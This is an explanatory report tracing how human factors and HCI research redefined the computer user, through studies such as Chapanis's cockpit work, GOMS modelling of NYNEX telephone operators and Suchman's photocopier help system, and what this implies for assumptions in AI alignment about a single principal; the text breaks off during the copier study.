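# From human factors to human actors: how the idea of the computer user changed, and what it means for aligning AI with one person

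## Background: the operator, the user and the principal

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the research field that studies how people use computers and how designers should build systems for them. It grew partly out of human factors (mostly called ergonomics in Europe), an older discipline that studies human abilities and limits so that engineers can fit machines and tasks to them. Researchers in both fields work with some picture of the person at the machine. For a long time this was usually one operator at one terminal, whose speed and errors a researcher could measure and perhaps predict. From the mid-1980s, a growing number of HCI researchers thought this picture left out too much. People interpret what they are doing, work with colleagues, and hold jobs in organisations with their own rules and interests.

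AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as the people they serve would want. Like HCI, it needs an idea of the person, and an influential part of its formal work models a single human with settled wishes that their behaviour reveals. This report is about what the change in HCI's idea of the user implies for that work.

### Human factors, from the steel works to the cockpit

*Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* (2021) quotes the International Ergonomics Association's definition of human factors as the science of interactions "among humans and other elements of a system". The word "other" implies that humans are themselves elements of the system.

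*Discovering the Human Actors in Human Factors* (Bannon, 1989) traces a central strand of human factors back to Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who studied manual workers around 1900. Taylor analysed a job in detail, redesigned its tools and prescribed the worker's exact movements. Managers would hold the knowledge of how to do the work, and workers would follow instructions, ideally without thinking. According to Bannon, Taylor admitted that his ideal workman for the jobs he had studied at the Bethlehem steel works would be "an ox".

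Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, a married couple who consulted for industry, took up Taylor's programme and later fell out with him. *Two Women Who Pioneered User-Centered Design* (Grudin and Williams, 2013) attributes the quarrel to Taylor's interest in time alone and his belief that workers were unintelligent and motivated only by money. The Gilbreths studied motion as well as time, along with training, stress and fatigue. Lillian Gilbreth, who received the first doctorate in industrial psychology in 1915, often began a project by filming and talking to unusually skilled workers. She spent months at a sales counter in Macy's, the New York department store, to learn what the work was like and what made it tiring.

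It is harder to say how far the Gilbreths treated workers as experts. Grudin and Williams's most direct testimony comes from one office boy, who recalled that the couple regarded the workmen they filmed as fellow investigators and used their experience. Bannon, who is less enthusiastic, grants that the Gilbreths were less tied to business than Taylor but adds that managers found many of their results useful. But if the office boy was even roughly right, the idea that workers know things designers do not is about as old as human factors, and the HCI researchers of the 1980s were not the first to have it.

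The Second World War moved the discipline into aviation. Accident reports increasingly cited "pilot error", and in 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at Wright Field, a military airfield in Ohio, had to find out why crews of certain fighters and bombers kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. According to Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, Chapanis noticed that the wheel and flap controls in these planes sat side by side and were identical switches or nearly identical levers. In the C-47, a transport plane, the controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. The wartime remedy was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of one control and a wedge on the end of the other so that crews could tell them apart by touch, and crews of the modified planes stopped retracting their wheels after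 landing.

Roscoe writes largely from memory and gives no counts, so "stopped" may be slightly too strong. The Association for Psychological Science gives the same explanation for the B-17 errors in its account of Chapanis's career. In any case, the argument rests mainly on the C-47, which had a different layout and no such error.

After the war Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at the same airfield, collected evidence on a larger scale. They asked pilots to describe an error that they had made, or seen someone else make, in reading an instrument or understanding a signal. The Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947) sorts 270 of these anonymous accounts into nine kinds of error. In 36 of them, or 13 per cent, the pilot misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet. In 47 the pilot read an indication the wrong way round, so the correction made matters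 worse. In 19 the pilot confused the gauges for engine pressure and engine speed. These figures reflect what pilots remembered and chose to report, not rates of error in flight. Pilots at every level of experience made such errors. Fitts and Jones concluded that better instruments could eliminate most of them, but only after a great deal of research into what people need from a display. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) describes a companion study of 460 errors in operating aircraft controls.

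Bannon argues that the early discipline fitted people to machines rather than machines to people. That seems fair to Taylor but unfair to Chapanis, who changed the lever and not the pilots. Bannon also complains that the human is treated as one more component, with a faulty memory and a limited attention span that the engineer has to allow for, and this is true of the cockpit studies. Roscoe's own description of the method supports the complaint. Engineering psychologists start from the output that the system should produce, work backwards to the functions it needs, and then decide which functions go to people and which to machines. They also select and train operators to get the best performance that the design allows. Nobody asks the pilot what the flight is for at any point in this process. There was little reason to, because the air force had already decided the purpose and the pilot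 had no choice about using the altimeter.

### From operators to users

Historians have written little about how HCI began, as *Machinery for managers* notes, and several of the existing overviews are by people who took part. One is by Jonathan Grudin, a programmer and cognitive psychologist before he joined Microsoft's research laboratory. *A Moving Target* (Grudin, 2012) starts with the division of labour around the first computers. Managers specified the programs and distributed the results. Programmers wrote the programs, for many years on paper. Operators ran the machine, setting switches and replacing vacuum tubes and, in later years, loading cards and tape and putting printouts into bins. Operators were paid the least of the three, and normally only they touched the computer. Grudin took his first programming job in 1973 and went two years without seeing the machine that ran his programs.

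When specialists in human factors first turned to computers, they studied operators. In 1959 the British researcher Brian Shackel published "Ergonomics for a Computer", about the redesign of a console. His American counterparts came from aviation psychology and kept its main aims, which were greater efficiency, fewer errors and better training.

Falling prices changed who used computers. The IBM PC, the Apple Macintosh and several rivals came out between 1981 and 1984, and software companies were now selling to people who had little or no training and often did not have to use a computer at all. Researchers call this discretionary use. In Grudin's example, an airline reservation clerk must use the booking system, but a traveller who books a flight on a computer has chosen to. The traveller also gets no training, whereas an employer can train the clerk. Companies realised, as Bannon notes,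 that the interface could determine whether anyone used a system at all, and they hired psychologists to work on it. HCI developed around discretionary users.

The change was partial, because users have different degrees of discretion, and it could be reversed. Grudin observes that word processing and email were optional until organisations came to depend on them in the 1990s, when they became part of the job.

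The psychologists who joined HCI brought a model of the mind, which Kaptelinin describes in *Activity Theory* as an information-processing unit with an input, a central processor and an output. Computer scientists described their machines in much the same terms, so the two fitted together into a loop in which what the computer displays enters the person through the senses, and what the person types enters the computer. Kaptelinin grants that the scheme has advantages. It gives a definite place to displays, perception, input devices and the user's beliefs about how the system works. Researchers could also use it for calculation, most exactly in GOMS, a family of models that use goals, elementary actions such as keystrokes, methods and selection rules to predict how a skilled person does a task.

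Kaptelinin objects that the loop is closed. People use computers to write to someone or finish a document, for reasons that matter to them outside the computer, and a model with two boxes and two arrows cannot represent those reasons. Researchers gradually took more of this context into account. *The Computer Reaches Out* (Grudin, 1990) describes the focus of interface research moving outward over four decades, from hardware to software, then to the user's thinking, and finally to social processes in groups.

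### Operator, user and actor

The vocabulary changed along with the research. An operator, in the human factors sense, is a person whose job is to run a particular machine. A user is anyone who uses a given system, for any purpose and however rarely. Bannon thought "user" was an improvement but still flawed, because it describes people by their relation to the designer's product. For example, an accountant who uses a spreadsheet thinks of herself as an accountant, and only the people who made the spreadsheet think of her first as its user.

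Bannon disliked the common phrase "naive users" even more. People may not know the technology, he wrote, but they are not "naive" about their work; the system designers are the ones who are "work naive". The remark is polemical and he offers no measurements for it, but it does separate ignorance of the technology, which users may have, from ignorance of the work, which the phrase treats as the same thing. He wanted to emphasize the word "actor", meaning a person who regulates and coordinates their own conduct in a setting.

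Not everybody adopted the same words. Grudin recalls that HCI researchers with a background in computer science found "operator" demeaning, while human factors specialists kept using it as an ordinary term. In research on business information systems, a "user" could be a manager who only read printed reports. Grudin learned this in 1990, at a management school in Los Angeles, when the head of the department asked him a question he could not understand. He took "users" to mean people at a keyboard, while his host meant the people who specified what the database should hold and read what came out of it. Both groups had a stake in the same system, but they could want different things from it.

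### The principal and the four assumptions

Alignment researchers often use the word "principal", which comes from law and economics, for a person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts and whose instructions it gives weight to.

For example, an employee tells an AI assistant that she has to be in Lyon for a meeting at two on Tuesday, and the assistant searches the timetables, picks a train and a hotel, and pays. She is a principal, and so is her employer if the assistant has to follow the company's travel rules. The hotel receptionist who answers the assistant's email is not a principal, because the assistant deals with him on someone else's behalf. The employee is also very different from Grudin's reservation clerk, and somewhat different from his traveller, because she might not use a booking system at all.

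A further party is the company that built the assistant on an AI model, quite possibly another firm's model. AI developers' rulebooks call such a company an "operator", but the word already has two other meanings in the literature. In human factors it is a person who runs a machine, and in GOMS it is an elementary action, such as a keystroke or a pointing movement. From here on, "operator" has only the human factors meaning, and a company that builds a product on an AI model is called a "deploying business".

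A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. The employee would rather leave at nine than at six, and would rather pay thirty euros more than change trains. A reward function is a formula that scores each outcome, with higher scores for outcomes the person likes better. Suppose the direct train at nine scores 10 and the cheaper one at six, with a change, scores 4. An assistant that looks for the highest score books the direct train. The formula can also score journeys nobody has mentioned, such as a direct train at half past seven for a price in between.

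The employee has never seen these numbers and could not write them down if asked. The assistant has to estimate them from what she does, for instance from the trains she accepted on earlier trips. An assistance game is a formal model of this situation, in which a machine helps a human whose reward function it must infer.

In its simplest form, a model of the employee and her assistant makes four assumptions:

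1. There is one principal, so the assistant acts for the employee and nobody else's instructions or wishes count.
2. Her preferences are fixed, so what she wants from a journey stays the same while the assistant learns about it and acts on it.
3. Her preferences exist before the interaction, so the assistant's task is to find out something that was already there when she typed her first word.
4. Her preferences can be read from behaviour, so the trains she asks for, accepts and cancels are evidence from which a machine can work out what she wants.

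## Predicting a telephone operator's working time, 1980 to 1995

GOMS came out of a small project at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which the company set up in 1970 to explore digital technology for offices. Stuart Card and Thomas Moran joined PARC in 1974 to build an applied psychology of people using computers, and Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University worked with them as a consultant.

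*The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1983) narrowed the problem largely to text editing by people who already know their editor well, and above all to how long it takes them. Card, Moran and Newell were experienced users themselves. They wrote the book using one of the editors they had studied, and thought they had performed perhaps a million editing tasks while writing it.

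Time was a sensible place to start because predicting it could settle practical questions. Card (1978), in *Studies in the Psychology of Computer Text Editing Systems*, timed people on standard tasks in several editors and used the results to predict when an editor would outperform a typewriter. Predictions could also spare designers some testing, since a designer who can calculate how people will perform can revise a design several times before anyone uses it. Kieras (1996), in *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability Evaluation using NGOMSL*, explains that testing a design on real users works, but that many HCI researchers thought it too slow and expensive for modern software development, especially when the users are specialists whose time is hard to get.

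### Adding up the keystrokes

Card and colleagues started from a simplified model of the mind, the Model Human Processor. A perceptual processor takes in what the person sees and hears, a cognitive processor decides what to do, and a motor processor moves the hands, eyes and voice. Each processor does one thing at a time, but all three can work at once unless one depends on another's output. The model takes its typical durations from laboratory experiments, such as about 100 milliseconds to notice a signal and about 230 to move the eyes to a new place. MIT's course notes *User Interface Design & Implementation* describe the model as a summary of decades of psychology research in a form that engineers can use.

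GOMS describes what this processor has to do in a particular task. A goal is something the person wants to get done, such as deleting a file. A method is a sequence of steps that achieves the goal, and each step is either an elementary action or a smaller goal with its own method. If several methods would work, a selection rule determines which one the person uses.

Kieras compares how users in the 1990s deleted and moved files and directories in two systems. In the Macintosh Finder, three methods cover all four tasks, because each involves dragging an icon somewhere. In PC-DOS, where users typed commands, the same tasks take twelve methods, because files and directories need different commands and moving a file means copying it and then deleting the original. According to Kieras, the time people need to learn a system grows in proportion to the number of steps in its methods. Designers can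 therefore compare the consistency of two systems by counting their methods and steps.

The simplest member of the family is the keystroke-level model. Card, Moran and Newell (1980) proposed it in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems* to predict only the time an expert takes to do a given task on a given system. The analyst lists every elementary action in order, including pauses for thought and any waiting for the computer, and adds up the times. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, points out that the analyst can do this before anyone builds the system or even a mock-up, if the specification is detailed enough to determine the sequence of actions.

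Suppose someone has their hands on the keyboard and wants to click on a word in a document, return to the keyboard and type five letters. DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis*, which is adapted from a book by the interface designer Jef Raskin, supplies a standard time for each action:

| What the person does | Elementary action | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
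| Thinks what to do | Mental preparation | 1.35 |
| Moves a hand to the mouse | Hand movement | 0.40 |
| Points at the word | Pointing movement | 1.10 |
| Clicks | Button press | 0.20 |
| Moves the hand back to the keyboard | Hand movement | 0.40 |
| Types five letters | Five key presses at 0.20 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | | **4.45** |

The times are averages, and some vary a lot between people. The University of Auckland's *Physical and device models* lists 0.12 seconds per key for a good typist, 0.28 for a poor one and 1.20 for somebody who cannot type. At these speeds, the same edit takes 4.05, 4.85 and 9.45 seconds respectively.

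The analyst also has to judge where to place the mental preparations. Suppose the editor also lets the person jump to the word with three keystrokes. Their hands stay on the keyboard and there is nothing to point at, so the edit consists of one mental preparation and eight key presses, or 2.95 seconds, which is a third faster. But the person may have to stop and think again between finding the word and typing the letters. Syntagm's *Keystroke Level Model Calculator*, a consultancy's simplified guide, puts a mental preparation before every action that the person has not fully anticipated. A second preparation would bring the total to 4.30 seconds and remove most of the advantage.

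### Newell and Card's case, and a reply

In 1985 Newell and Card made a general argument for work of this kind. "Design is where the action is", they wrote, and a psychological theory that can only evaluate finished systems will have little influence on HCI. They argued that a theory has to predict performance in numbers, from a description of the task and the proposed system, before there is anything for people to try. The prediction can be approximate, because an engineer choosing between two designs needs to know which is faster and roughly by how much. Researchers in this tradition later treated an error of up to 20 per cent as acceptable. Newell and Card also thought that hard, mathematical sciences tend to drive out softer ones, and they worried that computer science might push psychology out of HCI unless psychologists made their science harder.

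John Carroll and Robert Campbell replied the following year that the programme was severely limited in principle, rather than because it was young. They wanted researchers to start from the real problems of giving people better computer tools and work out what kind of explanation those problems required. Bannon also had doubts about GOMS.

Some of this criticism is hard to dispute. The worked example above is open to Kaptelinin's objection, since it has no place for the person's reasons for changing the word. Kieras, who spent years developing GOMS, acknowledges that the analysis can begin only after somebody has found out what users are trying to do. He calls that earlier work the most critical part of designing a usable system. He adds that GOMS covers the procedures people follow, but not the legibility of the type or whether a system suits the organisation that buys it.

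But a limited theory may still be useful if its predictions are good. In 1985 it was not obvious that they would be good outside the laboratory, and a telephone company provided a way to test them.

### Doing several things at once

NYNEX, the parent company of New England Telephone, employed a large number of toll and assistance operators, who answered when a caller dialled 0. They put through calls that needed special billing, such as collect calls, which the person at the other end agreed to pay for, and calling-card calls, which were billed to an account number the caller read out. For every call, the operator had to work out who was paying, at what rate, and when the connection was complete enough for her to leave the line.

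These were operators in the human factors sense, and they suited GOMS very well. In *Extensions of GOMS Analyses to Expert Performance* (1990), Bonnie John, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, describes how the company taught them each keystroke, each phrase to speak and each word to listen for. It taught only the most efficient method, so the analyst needed no selection rules. John assumed that the work typically involved no problem-solving. The operator recognised the type of call and followed the routine for it.

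Operators' working time was hard to predict because they do several things at once. In *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993), an ordinary GOMS analysis of one calling-card call treats the greeting, listening, reading and keying as consecutive steps, which total 17.85 seconds. The videotaped call took 13 seconds, with the operator keying in the card number while the caller was still reading it out.

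John's solution was CPM-GOMS. CPM stands both for cognitive, perceptual and motor actions and for the critical path method, which project managers use to find out which jobs determine when a building will be finished. The analyst draws a chart with separate rows for the operator's sight, hearing, thought, speech, eye movements, left hand and right hand, and for the workstation and the other computers in the network. Each row can hold only one action at a time, but actions in different rows can overlap. A line joins two actions if the second needs something that the first produces. The critical path is the chain of actions that takes longest, and it determines the length of the call. Actions off this path have slack, meaning that they could take somewhat longer without lengthening the call.

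Suppose an operator has to read a code on her screen at the start of a call. She turns her attention to it (50 milliseconds), starts an eye movement (50) and moves her eyes (180), so she is looking at the right place after 280 milliseconds. The network takes 400 milliseconds to deliver the code, and the workstation takes another 30 to display it. If both sequences start together, she waits 150 milliseconds for the code to appear. She then reads it (290) and checks that it is what she expected (50), so the whole step takes 770 milliseconds. Moving her eyes faster would not shorten the step, because she would just wait longer for the code. A network that was 100 milliseconds faster would save the full 100, but one that was 200 milliseconds faster would save only 150, because the code would then appear before she was looking at the right place.

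John also assumed that experts prepare for whatever is likely to come next. An expert operator looks at the part of the screen where information is about to appear and rests a finger on the key she will probably need. She can begin to act on the word "collect" before the caller gives a name. The videotapes did show operators hovering over keys while they waited.

Gray and colleagues measured on the videotape how long each phrase and pause in the conversation lasted and copied these durations into the model. In John's example of a collect call, the person who picks up the phone has to ask somebody else in the room whether they know an Ann before agreeing to pay for her call. The chart represents this as a period of listening with a certain length. Waiting politely for the caller to finish also takes time, since the operator must hear about 300 milliseconds of silence before she can be confident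 that the caller is done. CPM-GOMS therefore predicts how long a given conversation will take on one machine or another, but not what people will say or how long they will take to say it.

### Two workstations in Boston

NYNEX was thinking of replacing its operators' workstations. The existing workstation had a text display that received data at 300 baud, about 30 characters a second, and a keyboard with the keys grouped by function. When somebody answered the call, the code "CLD 1" appeared in the lower part of the screen. The proposed workstation ran four times as fast. It had a high-resolution display with windows and icons, including a telephone whose receiver came off the hook when somebody answered. Its designers had put frequently used keys close together and replaced common pairs of keystrokes with single keys.

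NYNEX estimated that cutting one second from the average call would save $3 million a year. Baecker (1997), in *Advanced Models of Routine Cognitive Skills*, shows roughly where such a figure comes from. Twenty-five offices with a hundred operators each, at $25,000 per operator, cost $62.5 million a year. A typical call took about 20 seconds, so one second accounted for about 5% of that cost, or $3.1 million.

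Everyone expected the new workstation to be faster. *The Precis of Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1992) reports that the manufacturer had predicted a saving of two seconds a call. In their 1993 paper, Gray and colleagues reconstruct the kind of simple calculation behind such predictions. They credit the new workstation with 0.28 seconds for every keystroke it removed and 0.88 seconds for displaying a full screen sooner, which gives an average advantage of 5.2 per cent across the kinds of call. They then weight each kind of call by how often it occurs and report an advantage of 4.1 seconds, worth $12.2 million a year. The 4.1 seconds and the $12.2 million look wrong, because no call in their list loses more than four keystrokes, so no call could gain more than 2.0 seconds. The simple calculation still favours the new workstation, and NYNEX was convinced enough to pay for a long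 trial.

The trial took place in a working office in the Boston area from April to July. Technicians replaced 12 of the roughly 50 workstations. Twenty-four operators, chosen from 54 volunteers, moved to the new machines after two and a half days of training. The researchers matched each of them with a colleague on the old machines who worked similar shifts at a similar speed. These colleagues did not know they were in a study. Operators in both groups had at least two years' experience and handled calls from real customers. The company's database recorded one call in ten, so no experimenter had to be present.

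This produced 78,240 calls in 20 categories. Gray and colleagues dropped five categories, mostly because the data were too few or looked unreliable. They also dropped one operator who had changed jobs, along with the colleague matched to him. That left 72,390 calls.

The researchers did the modelling separately, at the same time. They filmed eight operators handling staged calls on the current workstation and chose one call for each category. From these they built 15 models of the current workstation, then 15 more of the proposed one, which they had never seen an operator use. The second set kept the same conversations but changed the keys, procedures and response times to match the manufacturer's specifications.

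The models predicted that the new workstation would be 0.63 seconds slower per call. In the trial it was 0.65 seconds slower, or 3.4 per cent.

At $3 million a second, the extra time would have cost NYNEX almost $2 million a year. The 1992 paper gives a difference of 0.8 seconds, which comes to $2.4 million at the same rate. The papers differ because the earlier analysis pooled all the calls from all four months. For the later paper, Gray and colleagues left out April, when the volunteers were still getting used to the new machine, and weighted each call category by its frequency. The later figure better estimates what the company would have paid in the long run.

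The trial was not precise enough to establish agreement as close as that between 0.63 and 0.65 seconds. Before the weighting, the measured difference for May to July was 1.05 seconds, and the 95 per cent interval around it, calculated from the published analysis of variance, runs from just above zero to about 2.1 seconds. The models were also less accurate for particular kinds of call, with the predicted length more than 20 per cent out in 8 of the 15 categories and 63 per cent out in one of them. Many of these errors cancelled in the average. Others did not matter because they affected both workstations equally, for example when the staged call was longer than a typical one. One staged call was longer because the customer gave far more information than necessary and the operator waited for her to finish.

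The models seem to have got the direction of the difference right, which nobody else had, and its size approximately right. They correctly identified the slower workstation in 12 of the 15 categories. This was accurate enough for deciding whether to buy the machine, and it is what Newell and Card had asked of such models.

### Why the newer machine was slower

The models also showed that the largest part of the extra time came at the very beginning of the call. The new workstation filled the whole screen sooner but took 0.57 seconds longer to show the first line, which was all the operator needed to choose a greeting. She could not speak until that line appeared, so the delay was on the critical path of every call.

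Removing keystrokes helped less than expected. On one calling-card call, the new procedure removed two keystrokes from the opening, but this saved no time because the operator had been making them while she talked to the customer. The procedure also put one keystroke at the end of the call, when there was no conversation for it to overlap with, so the call took longer despite having one fewer keystroke in total.

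The new keyboard had a similar problem. On the old one, the key that ended a call was on the far left, so operators could move their left hand to it while the right was still busy. The designers of the new keyboard put the key on the right, near the number pad, to shorten the distance between keys. Gray and colleagues assumed that operators would now press it with the right hand, which would have to finish its previous task first.

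In the trial, calls on the new machine got shorter during the first month but not after that, although people normally keep getting a little quicker with practice for a long time. The critical path may explain this. An operator who is new to the keyboard may hold up a call while she looks for a key. Once she can find it in the time she would have spent waiting anyway, she probably keeps getting faster, but this no longer shortens the call.

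When the first figures came in, people at NYNEX generally thought something must be wrong with the trial, perhaps the training or the equipment. An early model of one kind of call helped explain the figures and gave people a reason to believe them, and in the end the company did not buy the workstations. The modelling was useful partly because someone had also run the expensive trial it was supposed to replace. The researchers recognised that without the trial, a surprising prediction from a new kind of model might not have persuaded anyone.

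The finding with the widest implications was that talking to the customer made up 64 per cent of the critical path, averaged over the 15 staged calls on the current workstation. Waiting for the computers made up 16 per cent, and waiting for the phone to ring or for coins to drop another 8. Reading the screen accounted for 5 per cent and keying for 6, so a keyboard that took no time to use would have shortened the call by at most 6 per cent.

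Gray and colleagues recognized that a typical laboratory study in their own field would have concentrated on the workstation's keyboard and display and left out the customer, who is difficult to control in an experiment. They suspected that the manufacturer had designed the new workstation the same way. Most of their suggestions for improving the conversation would shorten it. A recording of the operator's voice could deliver the greeting sooner, saving about 390 milliseconds, or $1.2 million a year. While the phone was ringing on a collect call, the operator could advise the caller to give their name first next time.

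### What the operators were doing while they talked

*Telephone Operators as Knowledge Workers* (Muller, Carr and colleagues, 1995) examined what operators at a second telephone company, U S WEST, contributed to a call apart from speed. Unlike the operators in Boston, most of them worked in directory assistance, where they looked up telephone numbers for callers.

The caller is supposed to give a place and a name, and the operator searches a database and reports the number. The average call lasted less than half a minute, and telephone companies cared about tenths of a second here too. But callers often do not know the name of what they want. One asked for something that sounded like "vialsystics", and the operator asked if they meant birth records, which the office of vital statistics keeps. Another needed a court, and the operator asked whether the case was about a moving violation, because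 that determines which court the caller needs. Muller and colleagues call this collaborative query refinement. They count it as knowledge work, along with operators' use of their knowledge of neighbourhoods, schools, local events and the structure of government agencies, much of which is not in the database.

They began with the company's trainers, who used cards to lay out the steps of a call. Some cards stood for the operator's goals and strategies. They used the results to list types of knowledge work. In autumn 1993 they filmed ten operators, recruited by the operators' union, for an hour each as they handled live calls. They then asked each operator to watch the tape and explain what they had been doing.

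Of the calls they analysed, 50 from each tape, 53 per cent involved at least one type of knowledge work and 31 per cent involved more than one. In more than half the calls, the customer volunteered something beyond the place and name that operators are trained to ask for. Knowledge work was more common in these calls, so operators seem to have used the extra information.

The following summer one of the researchers scored 410 calls handled by eight operators at another office 700 miles away, and found that 41 per cent involved knowledge work. The link between knowledge work and volunteered information was weaker and not statistically significant. The researcher had no tapes this time, so had to score each call as it happened and probably missed some of the less obvious cases.

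The percentages depend on a judgement about what counts as knowledge work, and a stricter reader of the tapes might have arrived at 30 per cent. Some people also hoped for a high number, since the company and the union were already rewriting other job descriptions to present employees as knowledge workers. The union also checked the study's results. But the examples are fairly convincing, and a system that accepted only a place and a name would have failed the caller who wanted birth records.

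Muller and colleagues also mention two earlier attempts to predict how new technology would affect directory assistance calls, both of which found large deviations from the models' predictions. One was a GOMS study at NYNEX by Rory Stuart and G. Gabrys, which Gray and colleagues had cited in 1993 as an early result of the effort to harden the science. Muller and colleagues think that unrecognised knowledge work may help explain the failures, though they did not test this. The explanation is plausible, since a model that copies its conversations from tape will go wrong if the new technology changes what people need to say.

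### Whether the two studies conflict

The Boston researchers had written that their operators recognise each situation and carry out well-practised methods instead of solving problems. The researchers at U S WEST found expertise in about half of the calls they looked at. These statements appear to contradict each other, but the U S WEST study took place at another company, mostly with people doing another job, and did not time anyone on two machines, so it was not a replication.

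Muller and colleagues did make one small comparison. On a weekday morning in summer 1994, one of them sat with a single toll and assistance operator at U S WEST, who had the same kind of job as the operators in Boston, and scored 128 calls. Thirty-eight per cent involved significant knowledge work, such as explaining how to dial abroad or diagnosing faults that callers reported. During a large forest fire in Montana that day, the operator helped one caller think of other ways to reach somebody on the far side of it.

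Only 46 per cent of the 128 calls were of the type that Gray and colleagues had modelled, in which the caller knows the number and needs help connecting or paying. Just 17 per cent of these required knowledge work. (The paper gives this as 6 per cent of all calls, but 17 per cent of 46 per cent is nearly 8 per cent.) More than half of the remaining calls therefore required knowledge work.

This result comes from one operator on one morning, and Muller and colleagues call it tentative. If it is roughly typical, the assumption behind the Boston models worked well for the calls they covered but described the whole job poorly. Gray and colleagues had reported that their 20 categories made up 88 per cent of completed calls at New England Telephone. But someone who rings to report a fault or ask how to dial Poland may never have a call completed, and so might not be counted in that figure.

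So the two studies are useful for different decisions. If a company wants to know whether a proposed workstation will lengthen routine calls, by how much, and which feature causes the delay, it should do what Gray and colleagues did. Muller's percentages would not help, because they contain no times. If the company is considering whether to automate the calls, or what to teach new operators, it needs to know what operators do for callers that is not in the written procedure. An analyst cannot discover this with CPM-GOMS, because the analyst has to know the procedure before drawing the chart. The chart would include the question about the moving violation as a second or two of speech.

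Neither study measured how well the callers were served. Project Ernestine had data on the length of tens of thousands of calls, but none on whether quicker calls were better. Muller and colleagues suspected that the operators' knowledge mattered a great deal to customers and helped make the job satisfying, but they had no evidence for either idea.

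## A photocopier that guessed its users' plans, 1985 to 1993

A GOMS model describes somebody who already knows the procedure. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC, instead studied people's first attempts to use a large photocopier with a computer that was supposed to guide them (*Plans and Situated Actions*, 1985).

Suchman became interested in the copier after field support staff reported that customers found it "too complicated". This puzzled the designers, because even the most complex photocopier is a fairly simple machine. She spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users work from written instructions. They were visibly confused, but so was she, and she concluded she would need video to understand why.

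For the next study, the same copier had an "expert help system", a program that displayed instructions on a screen, choosing them based on what the user had just done. The designers wanted to combine the convenience of a manual with some of the advantages of a human instructor. Suchman cites Julie Burke's 1982 dissertation, which compared ways of explaining how to assemble a toy water pump. Instructors in the same room as the learner gave a short description, watched, and said more if necessary. Those who had to write or record everything beforehand tended to describe too much, because they tried to anticipate every difficulty. Burke found that the instructor's ability to respond to the learner mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written.

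### From a stated purpose to a plan

The user began by answering questions on the screen, such as whether the original was bound and whether the copies should be two-sided. The program turned the answers into a job specification. Each specification had a plan attached, a sequence of steps for doing the job, and the program displayed instructions for those steps. The designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was following the plan, so the program could treat the plan as the user's own.

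AI researchers use the term "plan recognition" for the problem of working out a person's plan from their actions. It is hard in general because the same action can belong to many plans. The copier looked like an easy case because people could only want the things a copier does, and the machine forced them to do some of the steps in order. Users had also already told the program their purpose, so it only had to work out how far along they were.

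It did this with sensors, which could detect when somebody put paper in the feeder, opened or closed a cover, or selected something on the screen. Each screen of instructions ended with one of these actions, which brought up the next screen. For example, one screen had instructions to lay the original face down on the glass, centre it and slide a cover over it. The sensors could detect only the cover. Once it closed, the next screen appeared, and users naturally took this as confirmation that they had done everything on the previous screen correctly.

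After each change, the program started from the last step, printing, and checked whether the conditions for it held. If one did not, the program went back to the step that would satisfy it and displayed that step's instructions. Users therefore did not have to read instructions for things they had already done.

In one recording, two users found that their original was larger than standard paper, so they went back and asked for a reduction. One of them predicted that the Start button would soon come up, as it had before, and it did. The first time, they had gone through several instructions before reaching it. This time the program skipped those instructions because the cover was still closed. It had no record of the first attempt and could not detect whether anything was on the glass, but it did what a helpful colleague would have done, and the users noticed nothing odd.

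The same method failed them later. To make two-sided copies, they had first had to copy their bound original onto loose sheets. The two-sided copies came out with the pages in the wrong order, so they wanted to run the loose sheets again. They left the job description unchanged because their overall task was still to copy a bound document, and the screen showed the first instruction for that task. One of them eventually opened the lid and shut it again, saying "Maybe it'll think we're done." Suchman notes that this would have worked if the user had also moved the small cover inside. They finally changed their answer to say that the original was not bound. This was true of the loose sheets, but they had to work out for themselves that they needed to change the answer.

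### What the camera recorded

Suchman filmed first-time users because the designers intended the copier to be self-explanatory to people who had never seen it. She also thought experienced users no longer show how much work it takes to understand a machine. She gave people tasks she had seen cause trouble in offices and left them alone with the copier.

She encouraged people to work in pairs. Two people who operate a copier together have to tell each other what they think the task is, what they have done and what should happen next. A researcher can therefore follow their reasoning without asking them to think aloud.

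Her transcripts have four columns. The first contains everything the users did that the machine could not detect, including what they said, looked at and pointed to. The second has the few actions that its sensors could detect. The third has what the machine displayed or did in response, and the fourth gives the designers' reason for that response. Suchman could usually tell what people were trying to do, but most of her evidence was in the first column, which the program did not have.

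### One copy instead of five

Two users wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier made two-sided copies with an automatic feeder that took only loose sheets, so they first had to copy each page on the glass to make one loose master copy, then put the master through the feeder to make the five copies. An introductory screen explained this, but the users evidently had not taken it in.

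They copied the first page correctly, and one sheet came out. The screen showed the correct next instruction, which was to slide the cover back and remove the original. But one of them had looked at the output tray and told her partner, "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one." After a long pause the partner asked, "What do we do then?"

Suchman calls this a false alarm. The users were asking for help with what they thought was a mistake. The program could give them only the next step in the plan, which made no sense to people who believed the plan had already failed. The sensors had detected no problem because the copying was going correctly. The misunderstanding was about how the job was organised, and the only evidence of it was what the users said to each other.

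The misunderstanding continued later on the same tape, when the users had finished the master copy and were waiting for the machine to produce the other four by itself. After 11 seconds they began to wonder whether they had to repeat the whole procedure five times. In fact, they needed to lower the feeder. They had read this instruction aloud, but Suchman suggests that it sounded to them like tidying up after the job.

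### Four copies of the first page

Another pair wanted four copies of a document that was already on loose sheets. It had three pages. The instructions were to place all the originals in the feeder together, but there is no sign that the users read this. They seem to have assumed that the machine worked like older copiers, which took one page at a time. Laid out in Suchman's columns, and slightly simplified, the episode went as follows:

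| What the users did and said | What the sensors detected | What the machine did | The designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the first page in the feeder | Paper in the feeder | Displayed the instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
| Selected Start | Start selected | Made four copies, then displayed a message that they were done and the instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
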